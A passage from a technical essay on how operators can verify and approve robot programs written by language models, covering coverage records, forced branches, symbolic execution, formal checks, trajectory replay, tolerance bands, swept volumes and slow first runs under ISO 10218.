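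Reading the source can reveal all of these lines, but only if the reader knows what the functions do. If a primitive called `prepare_arm()` changed the speed limit and switched off the contact stop, its name would give no hint. Software can help by showing, next to the preview, a plain-language list of every call that changes a setting, writes a file or uses the network, with entries such as "This program turns off the contact stop."

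Giving the language model no way to write such lines is safer still. In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025), the model writes in a small robot skill language instead of a general programming language. A compiler checks each program and returns errors to the model, and the program goes to the robot only after it passes. If such a language has no instruction for changing a speed limit or sending a picture, no program in it can do either. This approach is less flexible, because the language must also include the instructions that the sweep and the force loop need.

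### Marking what the preview ran

For code that the run skipped, the simplest remedy is to say so. Programmers have long used coverage tools, which record the lines that a test runs. For a preview of the cup program with the cup in plain view, the record would look like this:

```
ran        cup = find("cup")
ran        if cup is None:              (only ever false)
NOT RUN        sweep_arm_along("shelf")
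NOT RUN        cup = find("cup")
ran        pick(cup)
ran        move_above("tray", 0.10)
ran        while wrist_force() < 15:
ran            move_down(0.002)
ran        open_gripper()
```

The previewed run executed seven of nine lines, or 78%. That figure alone could reassure an operator, even though one of the two missing lines moves the arm along the whole shelf. A sentence such as "You have not seen what the robot does if it can't find the cup", with a button that plays that case, would be more useful to an operator who doesn't read code.

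Full coverage doesn't mean that the program is correct. Suppose the operator watches a second run, in which the first `find` returns nothing, the arm sweeps and the second `find` succeeds. All nine lines have now run, and the `if` condition has been both true and false. But if the second `find` also fails, `pick` still receives no position, which is the fault described in the first section. That case runs the same lines with a different value, so the coverage record doesn't show that it is untested.

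Conditions with several parts cause a similar problem. *NEUROTESTGEN*, a system that generates tests for ordinary software, relies on a tool that distinguishes fully covered lines, partly covered branches and untested parts of a condition. The failure analysis in *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) found that partly covered lines could drop out of the list of things still to test, which can mislead people who trust the coverage figure. If the cup program swept the shelf whenever the detector found no cup or was unsure about one, a run with no cup would mark the sweep as covered, even though nobody had seen how the program handles an unsure detection.

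Coverage records can also guide the next test. In *SpecForge* (2026), which works on general Python code, a language model is given the lines and branches that no test has reached and writes tests for them. The process stops when coverage passes a set threshold or when several rounds in a row make almost no progress. The same process could generate a cup scene in which line three runs, so the operator would get a second preview without having to think of the missing case.

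### Making the simulator take the other branch

Preview software can force the branch by making `find` return nothing the first time. The operator then sees the sweep and can judge whether the elbow clears the bottles. If `find` returns nothing twice, `pick` receives no position and the fault appears. A forced preview can look absurd, because the virtual cup may be in full view while the program behaves as if it were missing, so it needs a caption such as "Suppose the camera does not see the cup."

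*Robo-Instruct* does something close to this automatically for mobile service robots. Its simulated world starts out empty except for the robot's position, and the software adds things when the program refers to them. When a program checks whether there is an apple in the room, the software picks an answer at random and keeps the rest of that run consistent with it. A program that picks up an apple without first checking for one fails in the runs where there is no apple. The software also rejects a program that picks up "apple" and then tries to drive to "apple", because the program treats the same thing as both an object and a place.

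It repeats this 100 times per program and rejects the program if any run fails. In the cup program, if each `find` fails half the time, both fail in a quarter of runs, so 100 runs would almost certainly include that case. But 100 runs would have only a 54% chance of exposing a fault that requires seven such answers in a row to go one way, and a 9% chance if it requires ten. Software that tracked the answers it had tried and chose a new combination each time would cover every combination in the cup program in three runs.

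The researchers built this to clean up training data. A small model trained on the checked programs wrote invalid programs 14% of the time on their benchmark, compared with 23% when they only dropped requests that never led to a valid program. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) used about 5,000 of these request-and-program pairs in training, with the simulator's result as a reward. Models trained this way should leave out fewer cases. An operator still has to judge each program, and this type of simulator can't help check the sweep because it records which room the robot is in but not where its elbow goes.

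A forced run also needs a correct outcome to compare it with. The RoboEval benchmark, from *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, runs each program in several starting worlds and checks each run against a rule for that world. One task is to go to Alice's office and tell her to come to the lobby if she would like to have lunch now. The robot must go to the office and ask her whether her answer will be yes or no, but it must give the message only if she says yes.

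If a program ignores Alice's answer and always gives the message, it looks the same as a correct program in a preview where she says yes. The error appears only in a preview where she says no. The researchers found that a rule for each situation is easier to write, and less prone to error, than a single formula that covers them all. Separate rules also suit operators, because anyone can answer "What should happen if she says no?"

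### Generating scenes that trigger the conditions

Software can also build a scene in which the condition really occurs, instead of forcing a return value. In *SceneSmith* (2026), a language model turns a task description into varied scene descriptions, the software builds a simulated room for each, and the robot attempts the task in every room. An AI agent then judges each result from the simulator's records and rendered images, so people don't have to write a success test for every scene, but its judgments may change from one run to the next.

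For the cup program, such a system might produce one shelf with the cup behind a cereal box, one with two cups and one with none. The first would test more than a forced return value does, because the detector would fail when the box blocks the view, and the preview would show whether the sweep brings the cup into sight. But the scenes come from the task description, not the program, so the sweep never runs if the model doesn't produce a scene with a hidden cup. It would make sense to also give the model the program's conditions and ask for a scene that meets each one.

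Random scenes are a weaker remedy. *RoboInspector* (2025) tested manipulation code from eight language models in scenes with randomly placed objects, and widened the area in which the objects could appear. This is a good way to find positions that the arm can't reach, but it does little for rare conditions. If a branch runs in 1% of random scenes, it still takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Software can do 299 runs overnight, but a person or a program has to judge them.

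Tests that a person or model writes in advance cover the cases their author thought of. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026), a language model writes a controller for a small wheeled robot, a set of tests runs it in a simulator, and another step repairs the code or the prompt after a failure. The model also receives the layout of the simulated world, including the obstacles, start and goal. The layout helps it write a controller for that world but gives it little information about a world where an obstacle has moved.

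### Checking every path without running it

Symbolic execution covers many runs at once. As *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) explains, the software runs the program with symbols that stand for whole sets of inputs instead of one concrete input. When it reaches a condition, it follows both outcomes and notes what must be true for each. For the part of the cup program before the descent, it would produce this list:

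| First `find` | Second `find` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a position | Does not run | The arm picks up the cup |
| Returns nothing | Returns a position | The arm sweeps the shelf, then picks up the cup |
| Returns nothing | Returns nothing | The arm sweeps the shelf, then `pick` receives no position |

The third row is the fault that full coverage missed. The list also gives the preview software the values to force, so the operator could watch one run for each row.

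The loop is harder because it can end after any number of steps, and each number is a separate path. If the software follows the loop for up to 60 steps, each of the two ways of finding the cup has 61 paths that differ only in how far the arm descends, for a total of 122. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of uses in computer security, lists this growth in paths as one of three primary challenges, along with solving the conditions that pile up along a path and modelling the program's surroundings.

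For robots, the surroundings are the main difficulty. A symbolic tool without a model of the tray has to assume that `wrist_force()` could return any number at every step, so it will warn that the loop may never end. That is true only if the tray is missing. The warning is still worth acting on here, because a limit on the number of steps would make the program safe with or without the tray. But an operator who got dozens of such warnings would probably stop reading them.

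A formal check tests only whether any path through the program breaks a particular rule. One common tool is Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. To check the rule "`pick` must always receive a position", the software uses Z3 to search for values that break it. For the cup program, Z3 would find the case in which both looks fail. If no such values existed, the rule would hold for every input. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses Z3 to check language models' plans for robots against safety rules before the robot starts. A rule against raising the speed limit would catch the first of the three invisible lines on any path, which no preview can do.

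*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies Z3 to control code for an industrial process. Of ten requirements, Z3 proved three for all valid inputs, and the team tested the other seven with random inputs. When the checking software couldn't translate a piece of code, it kept an old value. As a result, it reported one requirement as proved for 63 programs, including the best one, when the proof rested on a constant. The team found and fixed this before publishing, and the paper concludes that tools which verify generated code need tests too.

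Other teams check whole programs. Li and colleagues convert generated robot programs into automata, diagrams of all the states a program can be in and the steps between them, and then search the diagrams for violations of safety rules. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a verification tool for behaviour trees, a tree-shaped way of writing robot programs that specifies what to try next when a step fails. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025) combines a symbolic check of the entire generated program with a second stage that validates it step by step, using small programs that probe the situation. For the cup, a probe could test whether the gripper is holding anything after `pick`. This approach makes sense for robots because a check of the text can't determine what the camera will see.

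All these proofs depend on the rules, which people or models can get wrong. In a test that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. About 94% of its translations were solvable problems, but only 25% meant the same as the original description. Newer models surely do better, but an operator who can't read code can't check a formula either.

A correct rule can also miss the danger. One benchmark for factory controllers contains programs with logic bombs, hidden code that does harm once some condition is met. The versions whose bomb makes the program hang would have passed the obvious rule about the valve's safety, presumably because a program that hangs never puts the valve in a forbidden position. The rule "never press harder than 20 newtons" has the same gap, since an arm that never moves obeys it, so it needs a second rule such as "the cup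 ends up on the tray".

### Showing rules instead of one run

Operators could also look at the program in a form that shows all its branches and is easier to read than code. If a program has no branches, a preview of its motion is complete. This was the case in *End-User Robot Programming Using Mixed Reality* (Gadre, Rosen and colleagues, 2019), in which twenty people programmed a Baxter arm by placing a series of virtual grippers for it to pass through, once with a HoloLens headset and once on a screen. Before the arm moved, they could view its planned path as a trail.

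In the easier task, the robot lifted a block over a wall onto a platform. In the harder one, people adapted that program to a new starting position, a second block and a wall twice as high.

| | Headset | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed both tasks | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Mean time, easier task | 132.5 s | 189.4 s |
| Mean time, harder task | 145.3 s | 264.0 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 31.5 | 46.1 |

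The differences in time and workload were statistically significant. The abstract describes the harder task as involving conditional reasoning, but the interface had no if-then rules. People worked out what the new situation required, and the robot then followed a fixed series of positions. The results are good evidence that a headset helps people write straight-line programs, but they don't show how people cope with a program that chooses between actions when it runs.

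*PRogramAR* (Ikeda and Szafir, 2024) gave people such choices in a trigger-action programming system. The user draws three-dimensional zones in the real workspace through a HoloLens 2, then writes rules such as "If Box 1 is in Zone 1, then move Box 1 to Zone 2." An If-Then rule acts once, and a While-Do rule repeats as long as its condition holds. Rules whose conditions are currently true appear in green and the others in red. The user can also simulate a single rule, which a virtual robot carries out in the real workspace.

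A list of rules has an advantage over any run because its red rules show the user what the robot would do in other circumstances. Ten rules with yes-or-no conditions allow up to 1,024 combinations but take only ten lines. In the cup program, the case where the cup isn't on the shelf would have its own line, so a user would more easily notice if that line were missing.

Ikeda and Szafir had 17 people, aged 18 to 83, program a Fetch robot to move boxes of parts between zones while they assembled the parts. The oldest did a modified version, so the main results cover the other 16. Half of those 16 had never programmed a computer. Eleven completed the first task within its time limit, ten the second and eleven the third. Participants rated the system's usability at 77.8 out of 100, which is above average. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether rules work better than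 previews or code.

How people used the two displays is more informative. Seven participants said that the simulation gave them confidence in their program, but 11 of the 16 no longer saw a need to rely on it after the first task. The tasks then grew more complex, so people stopped relying on the preview just as their programs gained more rules that could go wrong. Four found the colours particularly helpful, and one of them realised from a red condition that a box was outside its zone. Five lost track of their rules, and one had forgotten which conditions they had already added.

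Most people also never had a finished program to check. Of the 11 who completed the third task, 10 kept adding and editing rules as the task went on. This works when the person stands next to the robot and watches, but not when an operator has to approve everything in advance.

A list of rules also doesn't show how the rules affect each other. "While Box 1 is not in Zone 3, move Box 1 to Zone 2" looks harmless, but the robot would never finish, because moving the box to Zone 2 can't put it in Zone 3. The colours wouldn't reveal this, as the rule would stay green throughout. The path checks described above would suit such programs well, since the rules have few kinds of conditions and a tool could search the combinations quickly.

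The only action in *PRogramAR* is moving an object, partly because of the robot's limited abilities, so its rules also can't express the cup program's camera sweep or its descent that waits for a force.

Ikeda and Szafir suggested that a language model could write the rules, and *MARCER* does this. The user can edit the trigger and can set the plan to run when an object arrives in a zone, so an operator reviews a generated program as a short rule. The researchers set out to explore how usable such a system is, which is a separate question from whether people notice a wrong trigger. Noticing one is harder here than in *PRogramAR*, where everybody was checking rules they had written themselves.

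## How can the robot be held to what the operator approved?

An operator who approves a preview expects the real arm to move the same way, but it may not. Suppose that in the preview of the cup program, the forearm passed 5 cm above a bottle on its way to the tray. On the real shelf it may take another route, because `move_above` calls the motion planner every time the program runs. The planner that Rosen and colleagues used, for example, rarely repeats a trajectory. The new path will avoid every object in the scene model. But if the bottle was missing from the model, the planner won't account for it, and the operator has only checked that the previewed path clears it.

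The program can change too, as it did when people in the kitchen experiment by Schroder and colleagues typed similar requests. If a robot's software stores only the approved request and asks the language model for a new program each morning, the robot may run a program the operator never approved.

The same program on the same path planner can behave differently than it did in the preview if somebody has since put a jug on the shelf or if a sensor gives a different reading. ManualsLib's *Safe Working Procedures*, from an older manual for ABB robots, warns that external signals can change a robot's pattern of movement without warning. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signaled the program to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

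### Replaying the approved motion

The software can prevent a rewritten program from running by storing the approved file and running only that file. It can also compute a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does, and refuse to start if the code doesn't match the approved file's. OSHA recommends comparing checksums as a quick way to see whether a robot's safety settings have changed since the last inspection. The checksum for a generated program would have to cover the primitives and any other programs called, since a called program can have its own speeds and positions.

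A checksum doesn't fix the path, because the same file can still call the planner. For that, the software has to store the trajectory and replay it. In *CoEnv*, the simulation system for several arms, the software records each arm's joint angles at the end of every primitive. The real arm then moves from one recorded pose to the next by changing all its joints at a steady rate:

angles = (1 − α) × start angles + α × end angles, with α rising from 0 to 1

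Replaying the recorded poses does not necessarily reproduce the motion between them. Suppose the previewed gripper moves in a straight line between two points, both 60 cm from the axis of the base and 60 degrees apart around it. If the other joints have the same angles at both ends, the real arm only turns its base, and the gripper follows an arc. Halfway along, the arc is 0.6 × (1 − cos 30°) = 0.08 m outside the straight line, enough for the gripper to hit a bottle that it missed by 5 cm in the preview. If the software stores a pose every 5 degrees, the difference shrinks to about 0.6 mm.

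A replayed motion also does not adjust to the current positions of objects, so the real arms in *CoEnv* could not correct small position errors. In one task, two arms had to lift a ball together, and errors of 2 to 3 mm per arm could leave a gap that prevented a stable hold. Four of ten attempts failed, all when the arms first touched the ball.

For the cup program, a replay would remove the force loop, so the arm would descend to the height at which the virtual cup met the virtual tray. If the real tray is 3 mm higher, the arm presses 3 mm too far, which adds 6 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and 150 newtons at 50,000. It makes more sense to replay the motion through free air and use the force sensor to control the last few centimetres. The operator would then approve limits for the descent, such as a maximum depth and force.

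### Stopping when the run leaves a tolerance band

Limits of this kind can cover the whole run. The software compares the arm with the approved preview many times a second and stops it if

|actual angle − approved angle| > tolerance

for any joint. Small tolerances add up along the arm. Suppose the six joint axes of an arm are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 m from the gripper, 2.5 m in total. If every joint is off by half a degree (0.0087 radians), the gripper can be off by up to 2.5 × 0.0087 = 0.022 m. That is more than twice the 10 mm gap on each side of the cup, so the gripper's position needs a tolerance of its own.

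If the force loop takes two seconds longer than it did in the preview, the arm is late but still on the approved path. The software can compare the arm's position with the nearest point on that path, rather than with where the preview had it at that moment, and limit the delay separately.

The band can also cover sensor readings. Before the arm picks up the cup, the software could compare the position from `find` with the one in the preview and, if they differ too much, ask the operator. Suppose the difference between two readings of an unmoved cup has a standard deviation of 5 mm along one axis. A tolerance of 10 mm would then stop about one run in 22 even though the cup hadn't moved, and a tolerance of 15 mm about one in 370. But the wider tolerance could also miss a cup that had been moved 1.5 cm, which matters if the arm replays the path from the preview.

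No band can reveal a perception error that was already in the preview, because the values match in both runs. A band around the arm's motion doesn't detect a new jug on the shelf until the arm hits it. Stopping isn't always safe, because if the arm stops while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing.

Industrial robots already have a coarse version of such a band. OSHA lists safety functions that restrict the space a robot can use, whatever its program does. But an engineer sets these limits for the whole installation, so they would allow the arm to sweep across the shelf while running the cup program.

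### Asking again after a change

Whenever the software makes a new plan, it can show it to the operator for approval, as the Brown system does before the arm moves. Getting approval is more awkward partway through a run, when the arm may be holding a full cup and the operator may have gone to another room. An operator who has to approve twenty harmless detours a day will probably stop looking at them closely.

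The software could request approval less often if it could identify which changes matter. A program that now sends the arm to a different object clearly needs a new approval, while one whose path differs by a few millimetres doesn't. To judge changes between these cases, the software needs some measure of where the arm will go.

### Checking the space the arm will sweep

The swept volume of a motion is all the space that any part of the arm passes through. Before each action on the real arms, the software in *CoEnv* divides the path into small steps, places every link of the arm at each step and combines the spaces they occupy. It allows the action only if the volumes V of any two arms i and j have no point in common:

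V_i ∩ V_j = ∅

If the volumes that the two arms would sweep through during an action overlap, the software discards the action and plans again from the current position. Two arms that would pass through the same spot at different moments of one action therefore also fail the test. But the test compares the arms only with each other, so an arm about to hit the table or a person would pass. The software builds the volumes from the arms' links, which presumably leaves out a brush or pot lid in the gripper.

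No arm hit another in 100 runs with two or three real arms. Even if 3% of runs led to a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of 100 clean runs. There were no runs without the check for comparison, so it isn't clear how many collisions it prevented.

The success rates are better evidence about planning than about the check. Over five tasks, the robots succeeded in 70% of attempts when a coding agent wrote and tested a complete program in simulation, and in 50% when a model chose one action at a time, though the two versions also used different AI models. Of the complete programs' 15 failures, 10 came before the first milestone, which in every task was a first grasp or contact. After that milestone, 35 of 40 attempts succeeded. Someone supervising such a run should therefore watch most closely until the robot has a firm hold on the object. The researchers supervised all their runs behind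 barriers, with emergency stops, and recommend that others do the same.

A similar calculation could keep an arm within the motion the operator approved, although *CoEnv* doesn't use it for this. The software would store the volume that the arm swept in the preview and widen it by perhaps 2 cm. A new path that stayed inside could go ahead, and any other path would need the operator's approval. An operator who had watched the preview as an AR overlay would have seen that this space was free of bottles, including any missing from the scene model. They would still need to look again before the run in case somebody had since put something there.

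### Checking the program against the map as it runs

A mobile robot often can't preview its whole run because it hasn't seen all the rooms yet. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeBot, which checks a program piece by piece while the robot carries it out. The language model writes the program in a small robot language with commands such as `goto` and `grasp`. A compiler then checks the program and turns it into a graph of its possible paths.

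A verifier then follows the graph and tests each command against the robot's current map and position. `forward 3` passes only if the robot has 3 metres of free space ahead, and `grasp "cup"` only if the cup is within the arm's reach. The robot carries out the commands that have passed and updates its map, and the verifier continues. If a destination lies in an unexplored part of the map, the robot first drives to the nearest point known to be reachable. If a command would cause a collision, the language model receives an error message and rewrites the program from that point. After five failed corrections, the task counts as a failure.

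Nie and colleagues tested VeBot with five language models on 35 simulated household tasks. It succeeded in more than 88% of them with every model, while three other methods, including Code as Policies, stayed below 60%. They then gave a real robot 15 tasks in a single room:

| Language model | VeBot | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B (the smallest) | 80% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 53% |

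A task counted as a success if the program ran without errors or failures such as collisions, so a robot could fetch the wrong bottle and still be counted as successful.

VeBot has no operator, and two of its most useful features would undermine an operator's approval, because the approved program wouldn't include the drive to the nearest known point or the commands that the model writes partway through a task. An operator could approve each rewritten part, and the figures suggest that this would add about one decision per task, or fewer. With GPT-4o, the real robot's programs needed 18 corrections in total, an average of 1.2 per task. If the one failed task counted as five corrections, as failures did in the simulated tests, the 14 successful tasks needed only 13. With Qwen-8B, the same calculation gives 13 corrections for 12 successful tasks. Some of these corrections will have fixed mistakes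 in the text before the robot moved, so they wouldn't have added a decision.

The check can go out of date while the robot carries out a command. If the robot drives 3 metres at half a metre per second, the check is six seconds old by the end, and a person may have stepped into its path. Nie and colleagues leave such unexpected changes to future work.

### Why factories run a new program slowly first

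A program can look right and still move the robot incorrectly, so factories test in stages. An engineer first runs the program in an offline simulator such as RobotStudio. Zhou and colleagues tested the programs they generated for ABB robots only in simulation, and didn't test how the programs would work with the separate controller that handles safety.

Next, a person runs the program on the real robot at low speed, ready to stop it. According to a manufacturer's manual on ManualsOnline, users should test the emergency stop and other stop buttons first, then start at 20% to 30% speed, because this trial can reveal errors in the program, the fixtures that hold the parts and the order of the steps. The actual speed at a given percentage depends on the arm, however. At 20%, an arm that can move at 2 metres per second moves at 400 mm per second, which is above the safety standards' limit for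 reduced speed.

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, reports that Part 2 of the standard requires a reduced-speed safety function with a limit of 250 mm per second or less. By default, the function must reach performance level d, the second-highest of five grades of reliability for safety controls. The standard has been harmonised in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it can presume they meet the essential safety requirements it covers.

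Because the limit is part of the robot's safety controls, a generated program shouldn't be able to raise it. The line `arm.set_max_speed(1.5)` from the previous section should have no effect while the robot is in reduced-speed mode. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) is an interview with a product expert at KEBA, which makes robot controls. Speaking before the new edition was published, the expert said it would require safe monitoring of the speed in this mode for Class II robots, which include all but the weakest industrial robots.

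ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* mentions two other modes, automatic and manual high-speed, with their own requirements. The older ABB manual allows only trained people who know the risks to use full speed in manual mode.

OSHA also gives 250 mm per second as the speed limit while a person teaches a robot its task, a figure already in OSHA (1987). Its current guidance still refers to the 2012 edition of the US standard, although a newer one came out in 2025. The guidance cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming and testing rather than normal operation. In one accident, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker, possibly because the worker didn't know what motions to expect. A preview could help with that.

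In the foreword to Part 2 of the new edition, ISO (2025) includes the task program in the "robot application" that the safety requirements cover, and notes that the risks vary with the program. A new program from a language model is therefore a change to the application, even if the robot itself stays the same. But the standard applies to industrial workplaces with adult workers and little or no public access, so it doesn't cover the cup program in somebody's kitchen.

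### What a slow first run shows

Even 250 mm per second is fast for a person with a finger on the stop button. If the person needs half a second to react, the arm travels 12.5 cm before it begins to stop. A 10 cm descent takes 0.4 seconds at that speed, which is less than the person's reaction time. At 25 mm per second, the same descent takes four seconds, and the person can stop the arm before the cup reaches the tray. An enabling switch, which the person has to keep pressed for the robot to move, also helps, since letting go is quicker than reaching for a button.

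A run that is slow enough exposes some of the things that a preview leaves out:

| What the preview left out | What happens in a slow run of the cup program |
|---|---|
| The cup is 4 cm from its recorded place | The gripper comes down over the cup's edge, and the person can stop it |
| A bottle is missing from the scene model | The forearm approaches the bottle, which the person sees if they watch more than the gripper |
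| The arm presses too hard on the tray | The force reading shows it, provided the software displays it |
| The cup slips when the arm speeds up | The cup probably stays in the grip |
| The sweep along the shelf | The arm doesn't sweep unless the detector misses the cup in this run |
| The program turns off the contact stop | Nothing unusual happens unless the arm hits something |

Repeated tasks can hide a fault too: the pyramid program that failed after six boxes would have passed a slow run of one.

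Slipping shows why speed matters. If the arm follows the same path at a quarter of the speed, its accelerations fall to a sixteenth. An upward acceleration a adds to the load in the earlier condition for holding the cup:

2 × μ × N ≥ m × (g + a)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.4 and each finger presses with 5 newtons, the grip can hold 4 newtons. At full speed, with an upward acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the 300 g cup needs 5.3 newtons and slips. At a quarter of the speed, the acceleration is only 0.5, the cup needs 3.1 newtons, and the grip holds. It would therefore be sensible to raise the speed in several steps after the slow run, with something unbreakable in place of the cup.

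A program that works at normal speed can also fail in a slow run. Suppose the arm is programmed to stop descending when the force rises by more than 1 newton between consecutive readings, taken 100 times a second. At 100 mm per second and a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the force rises by 2 newtons between readings, and the arm stops. At 25 mm per second, it rises by only 0.5 newtons, so the stop doesn't trigger and the arm keeps pressing on the tray. The person would have to stop it by hand.
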